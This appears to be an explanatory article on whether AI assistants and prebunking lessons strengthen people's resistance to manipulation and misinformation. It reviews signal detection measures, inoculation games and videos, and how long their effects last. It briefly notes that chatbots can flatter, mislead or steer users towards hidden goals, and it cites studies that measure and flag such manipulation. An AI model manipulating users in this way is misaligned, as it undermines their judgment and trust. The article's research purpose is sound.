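# Can AI assistants strengthen people's resistance to manipulation?

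## What is resistance to manipulation, and how can it be measured?

Resistance to manipulation is the ability to notice and reject influence that hides its aim or exploits weaknesses in judgment, while still accepting true claims and good advice. Teachers, journalists and psychologists have long tried to strengthen it with media literacy lessons, fact-checks and warnings about common tricks. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude offer a new kind of help. A person can ask one whether a headline is true, argue with it about a rumour, practise on examples it makes up, or have it flag possible manipulation in a conversation. The same systems can also flatter people, mislead them and steer them towards hidden aims. Whether the help makes people better at resisting manipulation on their own depends partly on how resistance is defined, and researchers have used different definitions.

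### Persuasion, manipulation and misinformation

Suppose someone is about to buy a used car. A mechanic points to the rust under the doors and advises against buying it. The mechanic is using persuasion, which is influence by reasons the buyer can examine. The dealer keeps mentioning that another customer is coming soon. The other customer is real, but the dealer is using manipulation, because he brings him up to make the buyer panic and skip the inspection. A well-meaning friend texts that this model never rusts. The text is misinformation, which is a false or misleading claim, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

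Note that the dealer said nothing false, and the friend had no designs on anybody. A fact-checker would clear the dealer and catch the friend. So spotting falsehoods and spotting manipulation are different abilities, and someone could be good at one and poor at the other. (They meet in the deliberate lie.)

Sources define manipulation differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at beliefs or behaviour. Within persuasion, it distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that must withstand the listener's scrutiny, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's capacity to reason. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone who lacks full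 awareness or understanding of the influence.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why. If manipulation is hidden influence, then nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure don't count, since the target usually sees what is going on. If it is trickery, guilt trips count, because they trick the target into feeling more guilt than the situation warrants, but nagging and peer pressure still don't. If it is pressure, quiet misdirection doesn't count. A definition that accepts either hidden aims or exploited weaknesses covers most of the cases but leaves unclear what they have in common. Some cases remain borderline under any definition. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs appeal to emotion and may tell a smoker nothing new, yet few people would call them manipulative. Researchers who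 label test items "manipulative" or "honest" are making judgments of this kind, so a participant who disagrees with a label is not always wrong.

Experts disagree mainly about whether the definition of misinformation should include intent. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* surveyed 150 academics, who agreed on "false and misleading" but split on whether intent matters. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) left intent out because it is a property of the person who shares a claim, not of the claim itself, and outsiders can rarely establish it. The report also tied its definition to the weight of scientific evidence at the time, which means the correct answers on a misinformation test can change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, but it later shifted to airborne spread, so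 a quiz on the subject from the first months would soon have needed a new answer key.

### What an AI helper can leave behind

Someone sees a photograph of a flooded airport, asks a chatbot about it, and learns that the picture is fake. What has this person gained? There are at least three possibilities:

- a corrected belief: the person now knows that this photograph is fake;
- a skill: the person will judge the *next* photograph better, without asking anyone;
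- protection from the tool: the person judges photographs better while the chatbot is at hand, and no better than before once it is gone.

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) draws a version of this distinction. It separates effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person is using it, from effects *of* the technology, which remain when the person works alone. In these terms, tool protection is an effect *with* an assistant, and skill is an effect *of* one. A corrected belief falls somewhere in between, because it can outlast the conversation but still cover only a single claim.

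All of these are worth having, and a person who has stopped believing a dangerous rumour about a medicine is better off even with no new skill. But it is a mistake to treat evidence for one as evidence for another. For instance, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that flags a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Participants who had it moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden goal. This is a large effect, but it was measured while people could see the flags, so it does not establish how they would fare a week later in an ordinary chat window.

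To find out whether a person has a skill, researchers need to test them without the AI, on new items, and after some delay. If the AI is present, the score reflects the person and the AI together. If the items are old, the person can answer from memory. Researchers also have to choose how much the new items should differ from the old, since fresh headlines on the same topic are an easier test of transfer than a new topic or an unfamiliar trick. If the test comes right after the lesson, a high score may reflect a recent warning, and a low one may reflect tiredness.

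Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) measured these things separately in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. Their 67 participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they first judged four pairs of headline and image as real or fake on their own. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, judged them again, and finally judged unseen items alone. The change during the conversation measures corrected beliefs and aided performance, while the unseen items test unaided performance within minutes. The opening round of the next session, two weeks later, tests unaided performance after a delay, and Rani and colleagues regard it as the cleaner sign of learning. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot's help, but the unaided scores showed no matching gain.

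A delayed test of this kind also needs a comparison group that takes the same tests without the AI lessons. Scores can change because people get practised or bored, or because the later items are harder, and without a comparison group researchers can't separate those changes from the effect of the lessons.

### Discernment and response bias

Even a well-timed unaided test can mislead if researchers score it badly. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes two ways a person might come to catch more false stories. They might improve their discernment, which is the ability to tell good information from bad. Or they might grow more suspicious of everything and reject more true stories too, which is a shift in response bias, the general lean towards answering "true" or "false". Much of the dispute over prebunking (warning people of a trick, with a weakened example, before they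 meet it) is about whether it changes discernment or response bias.

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate them. According to the John Templeton Foundation, its groundwork came from a 1947 memorandum on radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint blip is a plane or noise. Psychologists later applied the theory to memory, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts, and Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argued for using it on news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

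In signal detection theory, every claim a person reads arouses some suspicion. False claims arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some true claims sound absurd and some false ones sound plausible. The person judges a claim false when their suspicion exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the only way to catch more false claims while rejecting fewer true ones is to reduce the overlap.

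Two formulas turn this into numbers. Let H be the share of false items that a person calls false (the hits), and F the share of true items that the person calls false (the false alarms). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discernment. It is the distance between the centres of the two groups, and a person who cannot tell true from false at all has a d′ of 0. The second, c, is response bias, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. A c of 0 means no lean, a negative c a lean towards "false", and a positive c a lean towards "true". (Some researchers count hits on the true items instead. That leaves d′ alone and flips the sign of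 c.)

In an invented example, people take one of two training courses. Before training, they call 70% of false items and 30% of true items false, so z(H) is 0.524, z(F) is −0.524, d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. After course A, they call 85% of false items false, but also half of the true ones, so d′ is 1.036 − 0 = 1.04. After course B, they also call 85% of false items false, but still only 30% of the true ones, so d′ is 1.036 + 0.524 = 1.56.

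| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct, false items only | Correct, half true and half false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% | 70% |
| After course A | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 85% | 67.5% |
| After course B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.26 | 85% | 77.5% |

A test made up only of false items can't distinguish a course that only makes people more suspicious from one that teaches them to tell true from false. Both could raise scores from 70% to 85%. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, point to a study with a similar problem. Viewers of short training videos got better at naming the manipulative technique in a statement, but every statement in the test contained one, so there was no way to tell whether they would also have found techniques where there were none.

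Course B's c is −0.26 because the false items have moved further up the scale of suspicion, raising the midpoint between true and false items above an unchanged threshold. People still reject true items exactly as often as before, so the negative c doesn't quite show extra suspicion.

A d′ score can be converted into the probability that a person shown one true item and one false item side by side will correctly pick the false one. Researchers call this probability the area under the curve, or AUC. With the figures above, it is about 77% before training, still 77% after course A, and 87% after course B.

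Stanislaw and Todorov name two assumptions behind the formulas: suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of item, and the two curves are equally wide. If either assumption is false, d′ changes with the threshold, and researchers can't check either one from simple true-or-false answers. Short tests cause another problem. A person who judges two fake items can only have a hit rate of 0, 0.5 or 1, and z is infinite at 0 and 1, so researchers have to adjust the extreme rates or pool several people's answers.

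Many studies instead ask for ratings, such as from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), and take the average gap between true and false items as discernment. Higham and colleagues modelled raters who had identical discernment but used the scale differently. The gap was 1.00 for raters who spread their answers over the whole scale and 2.18 for raters who favoured the two ends. A course that only made people use the ends of the scale more would therefore appear to have doubled their discernment. Higham and colleagues recommend the AUC, which barely changed in the same comparison.

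AI help can also shift people's thresholds for evidence, and accuracy alone may not show it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared designs for AI-assisted decisions and found that their accuracy was similar. But people whose AI recommended an answer came to require less evidence than people without AI, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

### Why refusing everything is not resistance

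Whether course A did harm depends on how common false claims are. Suppose a person reads 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Before training, this person rejects 70 of the false claims and 270 of the true ones. After course A, they reject 85 false claims and 450 true ones. They now catch 15 more false claims but also reject 180 more true ones, some of which will be about medicines or elections.

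Undue doubt may already be more common than gullibility. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* disputes the idea that gullibility is the main source of inaccurate beliefs, and argues that people lose more accuracy by doubting true claims that conflict with their views. Because this doubt is selective, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, separate a person's overall threshold for accepting claims from "myside bias", the habit of setting a lower threshold for congenial claims. Someone can have an overall c of zero and still accept one party's falsehoods while rejecting the other party's facts. That person needs different help from someone who cannot tell true from false, and Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, call for matching the intervention to the problem.

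The same logic applies to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person and an AI disagree at first, and counts how often the person gives way when the AI is right and how often when it is wrong. Both counts matter because a person who never gives way resists all bad advice but also gets nothing from good advice.

Conversations are harder to score than headlines, because researchers usually measure how far a person's opinion moved, and opinions can move for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues tracked beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 and call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because the change may come from manipulative moves, honest arguments or both. If training makes people's opinions move less when they talk to a manipulative chatbot, they may have learned to recognize the manipulation, or they may have stopped listening to chatbots. To tell which, researchers also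 have to test the same people with an honest chatbot.

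## Does teaching people the tricks in advance protect them?

A prebunking lesson warns people about a trick before they meet it, shows them a harmless example and explains what is wrong with it. An AI tutor could give such lessons to almost anyone, but researchers who have analysed overlapping sets of trials disagree about whether the lessons work.

### From defending a belief to spotting a trick

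Prebunking grew out of inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He proposed that exposure to a weakened argument against a belief could prepare a person to resist stronger attacks on it, much as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the body to fight off the real one.

An inoculation against manipulation has two parts. The first, called the threat, is a warning that someone will try to change a person's mind, which gives them a reason to prepare a defence. The second is a weak attack together with its refutation. For example, a parent who believes that vaccines are safe might read about a boy who fell ill a week after his vaccination, and then read that with so many children getting vaccinated, some will fall ill the week after by chance. The parent then has an answer if they later hear a more gripping story of the same kind. McGuire argued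 that an inoculation doesn't have to cover every argument the person will face, and a later meta-analysis supported him.

Teaching people answers to single claims only helps those who already hold the right belief, and the teacher has to know which belief will come under attack. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) argue in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* for teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques instead. Many new rumours reuse the same tricks, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, so someone who knows a trick might recognize it in a rumour that appeared after the lesson.

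Teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques also needs a different standard of success. McGuire's inoculation succeeds if a belief doesn't change, so a parent who simply stopped listening would pass. Training in techniques is supposed to help people tell manipulative messages from honest ones, even when they have never seen them before, and that takes more than refusing to change their minds.

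### A game and a video

*Bad News*, a free browser game by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, teaches the tricks by having people use them. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes how the player tries to win credibility and followers by spreading misinformation. The player sees Twitter-style posts and chooses what to do next. The game rewards choices that use one of six techniques and encourages players who make a more honest choice to do otherwise. The six techniques are discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarizing groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Players earn a badge for each, and collecting all six takes about 15 minutes. More than a million people have played.

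Watching the videos takes less effort. Roozenbeek and colleagues made five of them with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each lasts about 90 seconds and covers one manipulation technique. The video on incoherence opens with a warning that misinformation may be coming, followed by an explanation of what is wrong with arguments that contradict each other and a harmless example from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept all the examples funny and non-political so that viewers of any party would not get defensive.

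In the laboratory trials, about 1,100 people per video watched either the lesson or a film about freezer burn, and then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had two versions, one with the trick and a similar one without it, and each participant saw one of them at random. They rated whether the post used the trick, whether it was trustworthy and whether they would share it. The table gives the gain in discernment on each question as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (not the d′ of signal detection theory).

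| Video | Recognizing the trick | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Not statistically significant.

People got clearly better at recognizing the tricks. Their judgments about which posts to trust improved only a third to a half as much, and their choices about which to share mostly improved even less. Apparently some people learned to spot a false dichotomy without treating it as much of a reason to distrust the post. The sharing figures are also weak evidence of what people do on their own accounts, because they come from stated intentions about made-up posts.

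### Tests on YouTube, Instagram and Twitter

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube ads. About 967,000 Americans watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, a random 30% of them saw one question about which trick, if any, a headline contained. One headline was "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." A comparison group of similar users answered the same questions without having seen the ad.

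Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognized the trick about 5% more often. The effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.09, which is at most 4.5 percentage points and just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect they cared about. Results varied a lot among the six headlines. The largest effect was an h of 0.21, or at most about 10 points, while a heartwarming headline about an airline showed practically no difference. All six headlines contained a trick, so the test didn't measure how often viewers saw tricks that weren't there.

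A newer study on Instagram found a much larger effect. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second ad to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The ad warned about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline that linked yoga to cancer as an example. One to ten days later, users could take a poll on whether a different headline was fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched the ad, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the comparison group, with 403 answers from each group. In a second poll five months later, the gap was 22 percentage points.

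The 21-point gap may partly reflect differences between the groups. Instagram doesn't let researchers assign ads at random, so they put users born in April, July or October in the comparison group, which is a sensible substitute. But of the remaining users, they polled only the 12% who had watched at least half of the ad. Those people were probably already more interested in the subject, and they answered the poll about two and a half times as often per showing as the comparison group did.

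The question was also odd. The comparison group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of them must have read the headline as a false dilemma. People who had just watched an ad about fearmongering could answer correctly by remembering its topic.

Neither study measured whether people believed the headlines or shared them. On Instagram, treated users did click a link to learn more about three times as often, but that was 0.31% of showings against 0.11%. (Jigsaw funded the Instagram study.)

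Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested actual behaviour. In two campaigns on Twitter, now X, they targeted 967,640 users with either the emotional-manipulation video or an unrelated one. They expected the first group to engage less with negative, emotional posts and to share less from unreliable sources. Neither campaign produced a clear effect, and the results changed with the statistical method and the time window, such as one hour or 24. They think the most likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that people assigned to the video didn't really watch it. If they are right, nobody yet knows whether people who take in the lesson share differently, but a campaign that most people scroll past won't change much on a real platform even if the lesson works.

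The remaining evidence comes from more artificial settings. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, mentions one experiment on a simulated social network in which inoculated people engaged less with misinformation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports trials of a game called *Bad Vaxx* with 2,326 people. Players got better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content and became less willing to share it. The version in which players fight misinformation worked better than the one in which they spread it, as they do in *Bad News*.

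### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Both sides of the dispute agree that people tend to rate false items as less reliable after prebunking, but they disagree about how prebunking affects ratings of true items.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using methods that separate discernment from response bias, a general tendency to call news true or false. Players called more news false, including true news. When the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart.

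*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) compared the game *Bad News* with an unrelated game and concluded that *Bad News* made people better at spotting misinformation techniques. When its data were reanalysed, players had shifted towards answering "false" by 0.47 standard deviations, while their discernment had risen by only 0.09, too little to rule out chance. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) tested players on misinformation that had gone viral. In the reanalysis of its data, the shift towards "false" was 0.37 and the gain in discernment was 0.02.

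Two datasets did show better discernment. One came from the first evaluation of *Bad News*, which had more than 14,000 players. Nearly everyone already rated its true headlines as reliable because they covered such big stories, so players who had become more suspicious in general might still have accepted them. In the other, from India, 1,002 people improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but they all judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier.

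Seabrooke and colleagues checked this by repeating the Indian test with 150 people and swapping the order of the two headline sets for half of them. The AUC, the chance of picking out the true item from a true and false pair, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Response bias did not change overall either. People who saw the headlines in the original order improved no more than the rest, so it is still unclear why the first study found such a large gain. The repeat was small, used only two true and six fake headlines each time, and had no comparison group, so although it is decent evidence against a large benefit, it is weak evidence against a small one.

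Defenders of prebunking responded with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, with no added response bias.

A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments never tested in the same trial through shared comparison groups. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, inoculation, media literacy lessons and an exercise in writing letters to elders did not improve discernment but made people more likely to call information false. Paying people for correct answers improved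 discernment without that side effect, which suggests that some mistakes come from lack of effort rather than lack of skill.

### Why the analyses disagree

The network meta-analysis matters least because it contains so little prebunking of the kind in dispute. According to the preprint's supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation, compared with 5,015 who received media literacy lessons. In the extended analysis, 2,711 people received inoculation and another 1,466 received inoculation with feedback. The researchers also discarded answers at the midpoint of the rating scales and excluded participants with missing values, for an overall loss of 28%. The finding on inoculation is therefore much less certain than one would expect from the total of 30,530.

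Simchon and colleagues may disagree with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham about discernment less than it seems. In Seabrooke and colleagues' table of reanalysed effects for *Bad News*, all but one of the effect sizes for players' discernment are above zero, though most are small and many are not significant. Pooling many small gains can reveal a clear average gain. Some of the gain may come from practice, though, because the same table shows slight gains in two groups that played an unrelated game.

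They also list a Swedish classroom study of 516 students, whose average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the game. They dismiss this as negligible because the reported effect size is 0.06. But the figures don't fit together. AUC scores lie between 0 and 1, and with averages that high they can't vary enough for a rise of 0.04 to be as little as 0.06 standard deviations. Taken at face value, the students' errors fell from 13% to 9%, which a teacher might well want. (That study had no comparison group either, and the students saw the same items twice.)

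The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain. In several of the reanalysed studies, players shifted towards "false" by 0.4 standard deviations or more, and pooling alone would not make such shifts disappear. Comparison groups might account for part of the disagreement. Simchon and colleagues compare inoculated people with control groups, which removes changes that would have happened without the training, while many of the older studies had no control group. In one experiment, people who had *not* played *Bad News* also grew more suspicious between the two tests, but only by 0.55 against the players' 1.40, so such changes explain only part of the players' increase.

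The test items probably matter more than the statistics. In the video trials, the two versions of a post differed mainly in whether they contained the trick, so people who had just learned it had an obvious advantage. The manipulative versions were not always false. Real news is less clear-cut. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in highly polarized terms, so a player who has learned to treat polarization as a sign of misinformation could misjudge accurate reporting.

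Someone could therefore get better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones without getting better at telling true news from false. There is some direct evidence for this from one large trial by Pennycook and colleagues, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved people's judgment of what was true only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

Van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who helped to create the videos, co-wrote the favourable meta-analysis, and all 33 experiments came from their extended research group. Stafford credits them with preregistering the analysis and sharing the data, but warns that if the experiments share a flaw, such as unrealistic test items, having 33 of them doesn't help much. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham declared no conflicts of interest, though they did not preregister their reanalysis. The Southampton group also recommends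 its own alternative, inductive learning, in which people learn from many examples instead of explicit rules.

An outside team is working on a study that could help to settle this. In December 2024, Altay and Pfänder registered a plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation* (2024), to reanalyse the whole literature with signal detection theory. They have not yet reported final results. In June 2025, they presented interim data from 13 experiments, none of them on inoculation, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025). They concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether interventions help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical.

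In a new trial, researchers outside both camps randomly assigned 749 Americans to one of five groups (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*). The group with the full lesson read descriptions of 13 kinds of persuasion strategy common in misinformation, practised spotting them in three claims, and got a reminder that using one does not by itself make a claim false. Everyone then rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by AI.

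The full lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims, the main measure, by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which was not a significant improvement over no lesson. The AUC, a better measure of discernment, rose from 76% to 80%, but this difference was only just significant before correction for multiple tests. The benefit was mostly on topics people found unfamiliar, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was nearly the same in all five groups.

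This is encouraging evidence that the lesson makes people more suspicious, but weaker evidence that it makes them more skilled. The results call for some caution because participants reported their familiarity after the lesson, and more people dropped out of the groups that had to study the strategies (85% finished, against 92% elsewhere). The pattern still makes sense, since people who know the facts can judge a claim directly, while those who don't have little to go on except how someone tries to persuade them.

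### What added suspicion would cost

Critics care about response bias because most of the news people see is true. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier argued in 2022 that most people see so little misinformation that fighting it can improve their beliefs only slightly, and that raising trust in reliable news could do more. If one news item in twenty is false, a lesson that makes people reject one more of every hundred true items must also make them reject 19 more of every hundred false items to prevent as many mistakes as it causes.

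That assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can be worse. In their example, people who doubt the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may go unvaccinated, while people who believe that 5G masts cause the disease may vandalize a mast. But the stakes vary, and one could just as easily pick a deadly falsehood and a trivial truth, so the example doesn't show which error is worse in general.

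*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These interventions reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. Stafford counts this as independent evidence against inoculation, but the experiments didn't test inoculation. The results are a reason to check whether prebunking has the same problem, but they don't prove that it does.

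Prebunking researchers reply that the extra suspicion may be an artefact of the experiments, and that it may be avoidable. The APA statement raises the first possibility for studies that show people more false items than true ones, since participants could reasonably become warier as they go along. But such studies don't always have this effect. Guo and colleagues used nearly twice as many false claims as true ones, and Seabrooke and colleagues used three times as many, yet neither found a significant overall rise in suspicion. Other results also suggest that the extra suspicion is avoidable. In exploratory analyses in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements against climate action and had no meaningful effect on their judgment of true ones.

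The other reply is that the critics define the problem too narrowly. Van der Linden and colleagues say that misleading and propagandistic content is more common than the small share of fabricated news suggests, and that it can affect attitudes much more than outright falsehoods do. On this view, the calculation based on one false item in twenty leaves out most of the content that prebunking is meant to counter.

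This is a fair point, but it makes the training harder to test. If the target is manipulation rather than falsehood, the honest items in a test should include some that resemble manipulation. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message can be emotional without being fallacious. For example, a health agency that announces a deadly outbreak will rightly alarm people. Neither the YouTube test nor the Instagram poll included such a warning, so neither could show whether viewers would still take one seriously.

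## How long does the protection last?

A lesson about manipulation is of little use if people forget it before they need it, but most trials of prebunking test people within minutes. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans, who learned from a written message, a game or a short video and were tested right away, after about ten days or after about a month. Some also got a booster, a repetition or reminder of the lesson, around the tenth day.

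The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had no lesson. Each row uses a different test, so comparisons within a row are more meaningful than comparisons between rows.

| Lesson | Right away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24* | * | * |
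| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

*Not statistically significant.

### How fast a written lesson fades

The text experiment had 1,825 participants. The lesson combined a message about the scientific consensus on climate change with an inoculation against misinformation about it. Everyone then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. The correct answer is 97%. Without the lesson, the petition lowered people's average estimate from 84% to 80%. When people read the lesson just before the petition, their average estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

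After eight days, 52% of the initial effect was left, and after 29 days, 38%. Maertens and colleagues compare this to an exponential forgetting curve, on which people lose the same fraction of what remains every day. But the averages don't follow such a curve closely. At the rate of the first eight days, the effect would halve every eight and a half days, and only 9% of it would be left after 29 days. A curve that flattens out fits better. For example, if the share left after *t* days is

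(1 + t)^−0.29

then 53% is left after eight days and 37% after 29.

Predictions depend heavily on the choice of curve. On the flatter curve, 27% of the effect would remain after three months. But the margins of error are wide enough to allow an exponential curve that halves every two weeks, and on that curve only about 1% would remain. Measurements on three dates within one month are not enough to tell whether the protection lasts or disappears.

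The booster in this experiment was the same text again. People who got it still showed 64% of the initial effect after 29 days, but their advantage over people who had read the text only once was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They had also seen the lesson more recently, 21 days before the test instead of 29. On the flatter curve, a single lesson 21 days before the test would leave an effect of about 0.30, compared with the 0.48 they showed. The second reading may therefore have done more than make the lesson more recent, but 0.30 is within the margin of error, and no group read the text only on the later date.

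People had learned the answer to one question and were then tested on it, so what they retained was closer to a corrected belief than to a skill. The test doesn't show whether they would have recognized that a petition about vaccines was misleading.

### Why the video results conflict

The game *Bad News* teaches a skill, and its effect faded faster. Right after playing, players rated misleading posts as much less reliable than non-players did. Nine days later, the difference was under a third as large and no longer statistically significant. After 29 days, there was no significant effect even among people who had played a five-minute booster version of the game.

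The game may still have had a lasting effect that the experiment was too small to detect. About half of the participants due to be tested after a month dropped out, which left an average of 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The margin of error after nine days runs from no effect to an effect of 0.50. In the article's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected to Maertens and colleagues calling such results "mixed" evidence, and they changed the label to "no evidence" or "inconclusive". Their discussion still lists the booster game among the boosters that work. The game helped people remember the lesson but did not significantly change how they rated misleading posts.

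The test also counted only ratings of misleading posts, so, like many older studies of the game, it can't distinguish players who became better judges from players who just became more suspicious. Some of the effect that faded could have been suspicion.

Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that the video's effect can last for a month, but in their discussion they write that it lost significance within two weeks unless people got a booster. The two-week finding fits the first video experiment, where the researchers tested separate groups on each date, so nobody had practised before the delayed test. The one-month finding fits the last video experiment, where everyone judged ten posts right after the video and judged posts again a month later. People who had seen the video only once still had 78% of the initial effect, so the first test seems to have worked as a booster.

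Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested whether the protection from an inoculation video lasts longer when people take a test right after watching it. Some people rated posts right after the video and again 48 hours later, while others rated them only at 48 hours. After 48 hours, the effect was 0.42 for people who had taken the immediate test and 0.01 for those who hadn't. A second experiment with a game gave very similar results and suggested that the immediate test helped by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

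This is bad news for video campaigns. YouTube viewers aren't asked to judge ten posts after an ad, so the 0.01 result is probably the one that applies to them. The Instagram study's lasting gap seems to point the other way, but people could answer its poll just by remembering the ad's topic, which isn't enough to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

Another reviewer objected to the words "inoculation" and "long-term", arguing that nobody would call a vaccine long-term if it had only been shown to work for 30 days. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers use "long-term" for anything beyond a few seconds. This is true, but few readers of a headline about misinformation would take it that way. Maertens and colleagues kept both words and added a warning that psychological inoculation protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner. They also predicted that the effects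 would last for many months after more than five boosters, which is a reasonable guess, but none of their experiments gave anyone more than one booster.

### What people need to remember

Inoculation theorists have traditionally emphasized the threat and the motivation it creates. Maertens and colleagues instead propose a memory-motivation model, in which motivation helps people learn the lesson but how long they stay protected depends mainly on how much of it they remember.

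The researchers measured memory with 12 questions about the content of the lesson, such as which example the video had used. To measure motivation, they asked people how much they agreed that, for example, thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it. Across the experiments, memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. Repeating the lesson improved memory but didn't make people more motivated.

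The last video experiment tried to separate the two. About nine days after the first video, people watched one of these:

- an unrelated video;
- the original 30-second video again;
- a threat booster, with emotional music and a warning about manipulative content but no explanation of how the manipulation works;
- a memory booster, which explained the trick again without the music or the warning.

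After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 with the unrelated video, 0.26 with the threat booster and 0.44 with the memory booster. The gap between the memory booster and the unrelated video is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. If people will get only one reminder, it should explain the trick again.

I would be more careful about the theory behind this advice.

 

The threat booster failed to increase people's motivation, so the experiment does not show that motivation is unimportant. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the article, doubted that the threat booster could have worked, because a warning with no content gives people nothing to think through.

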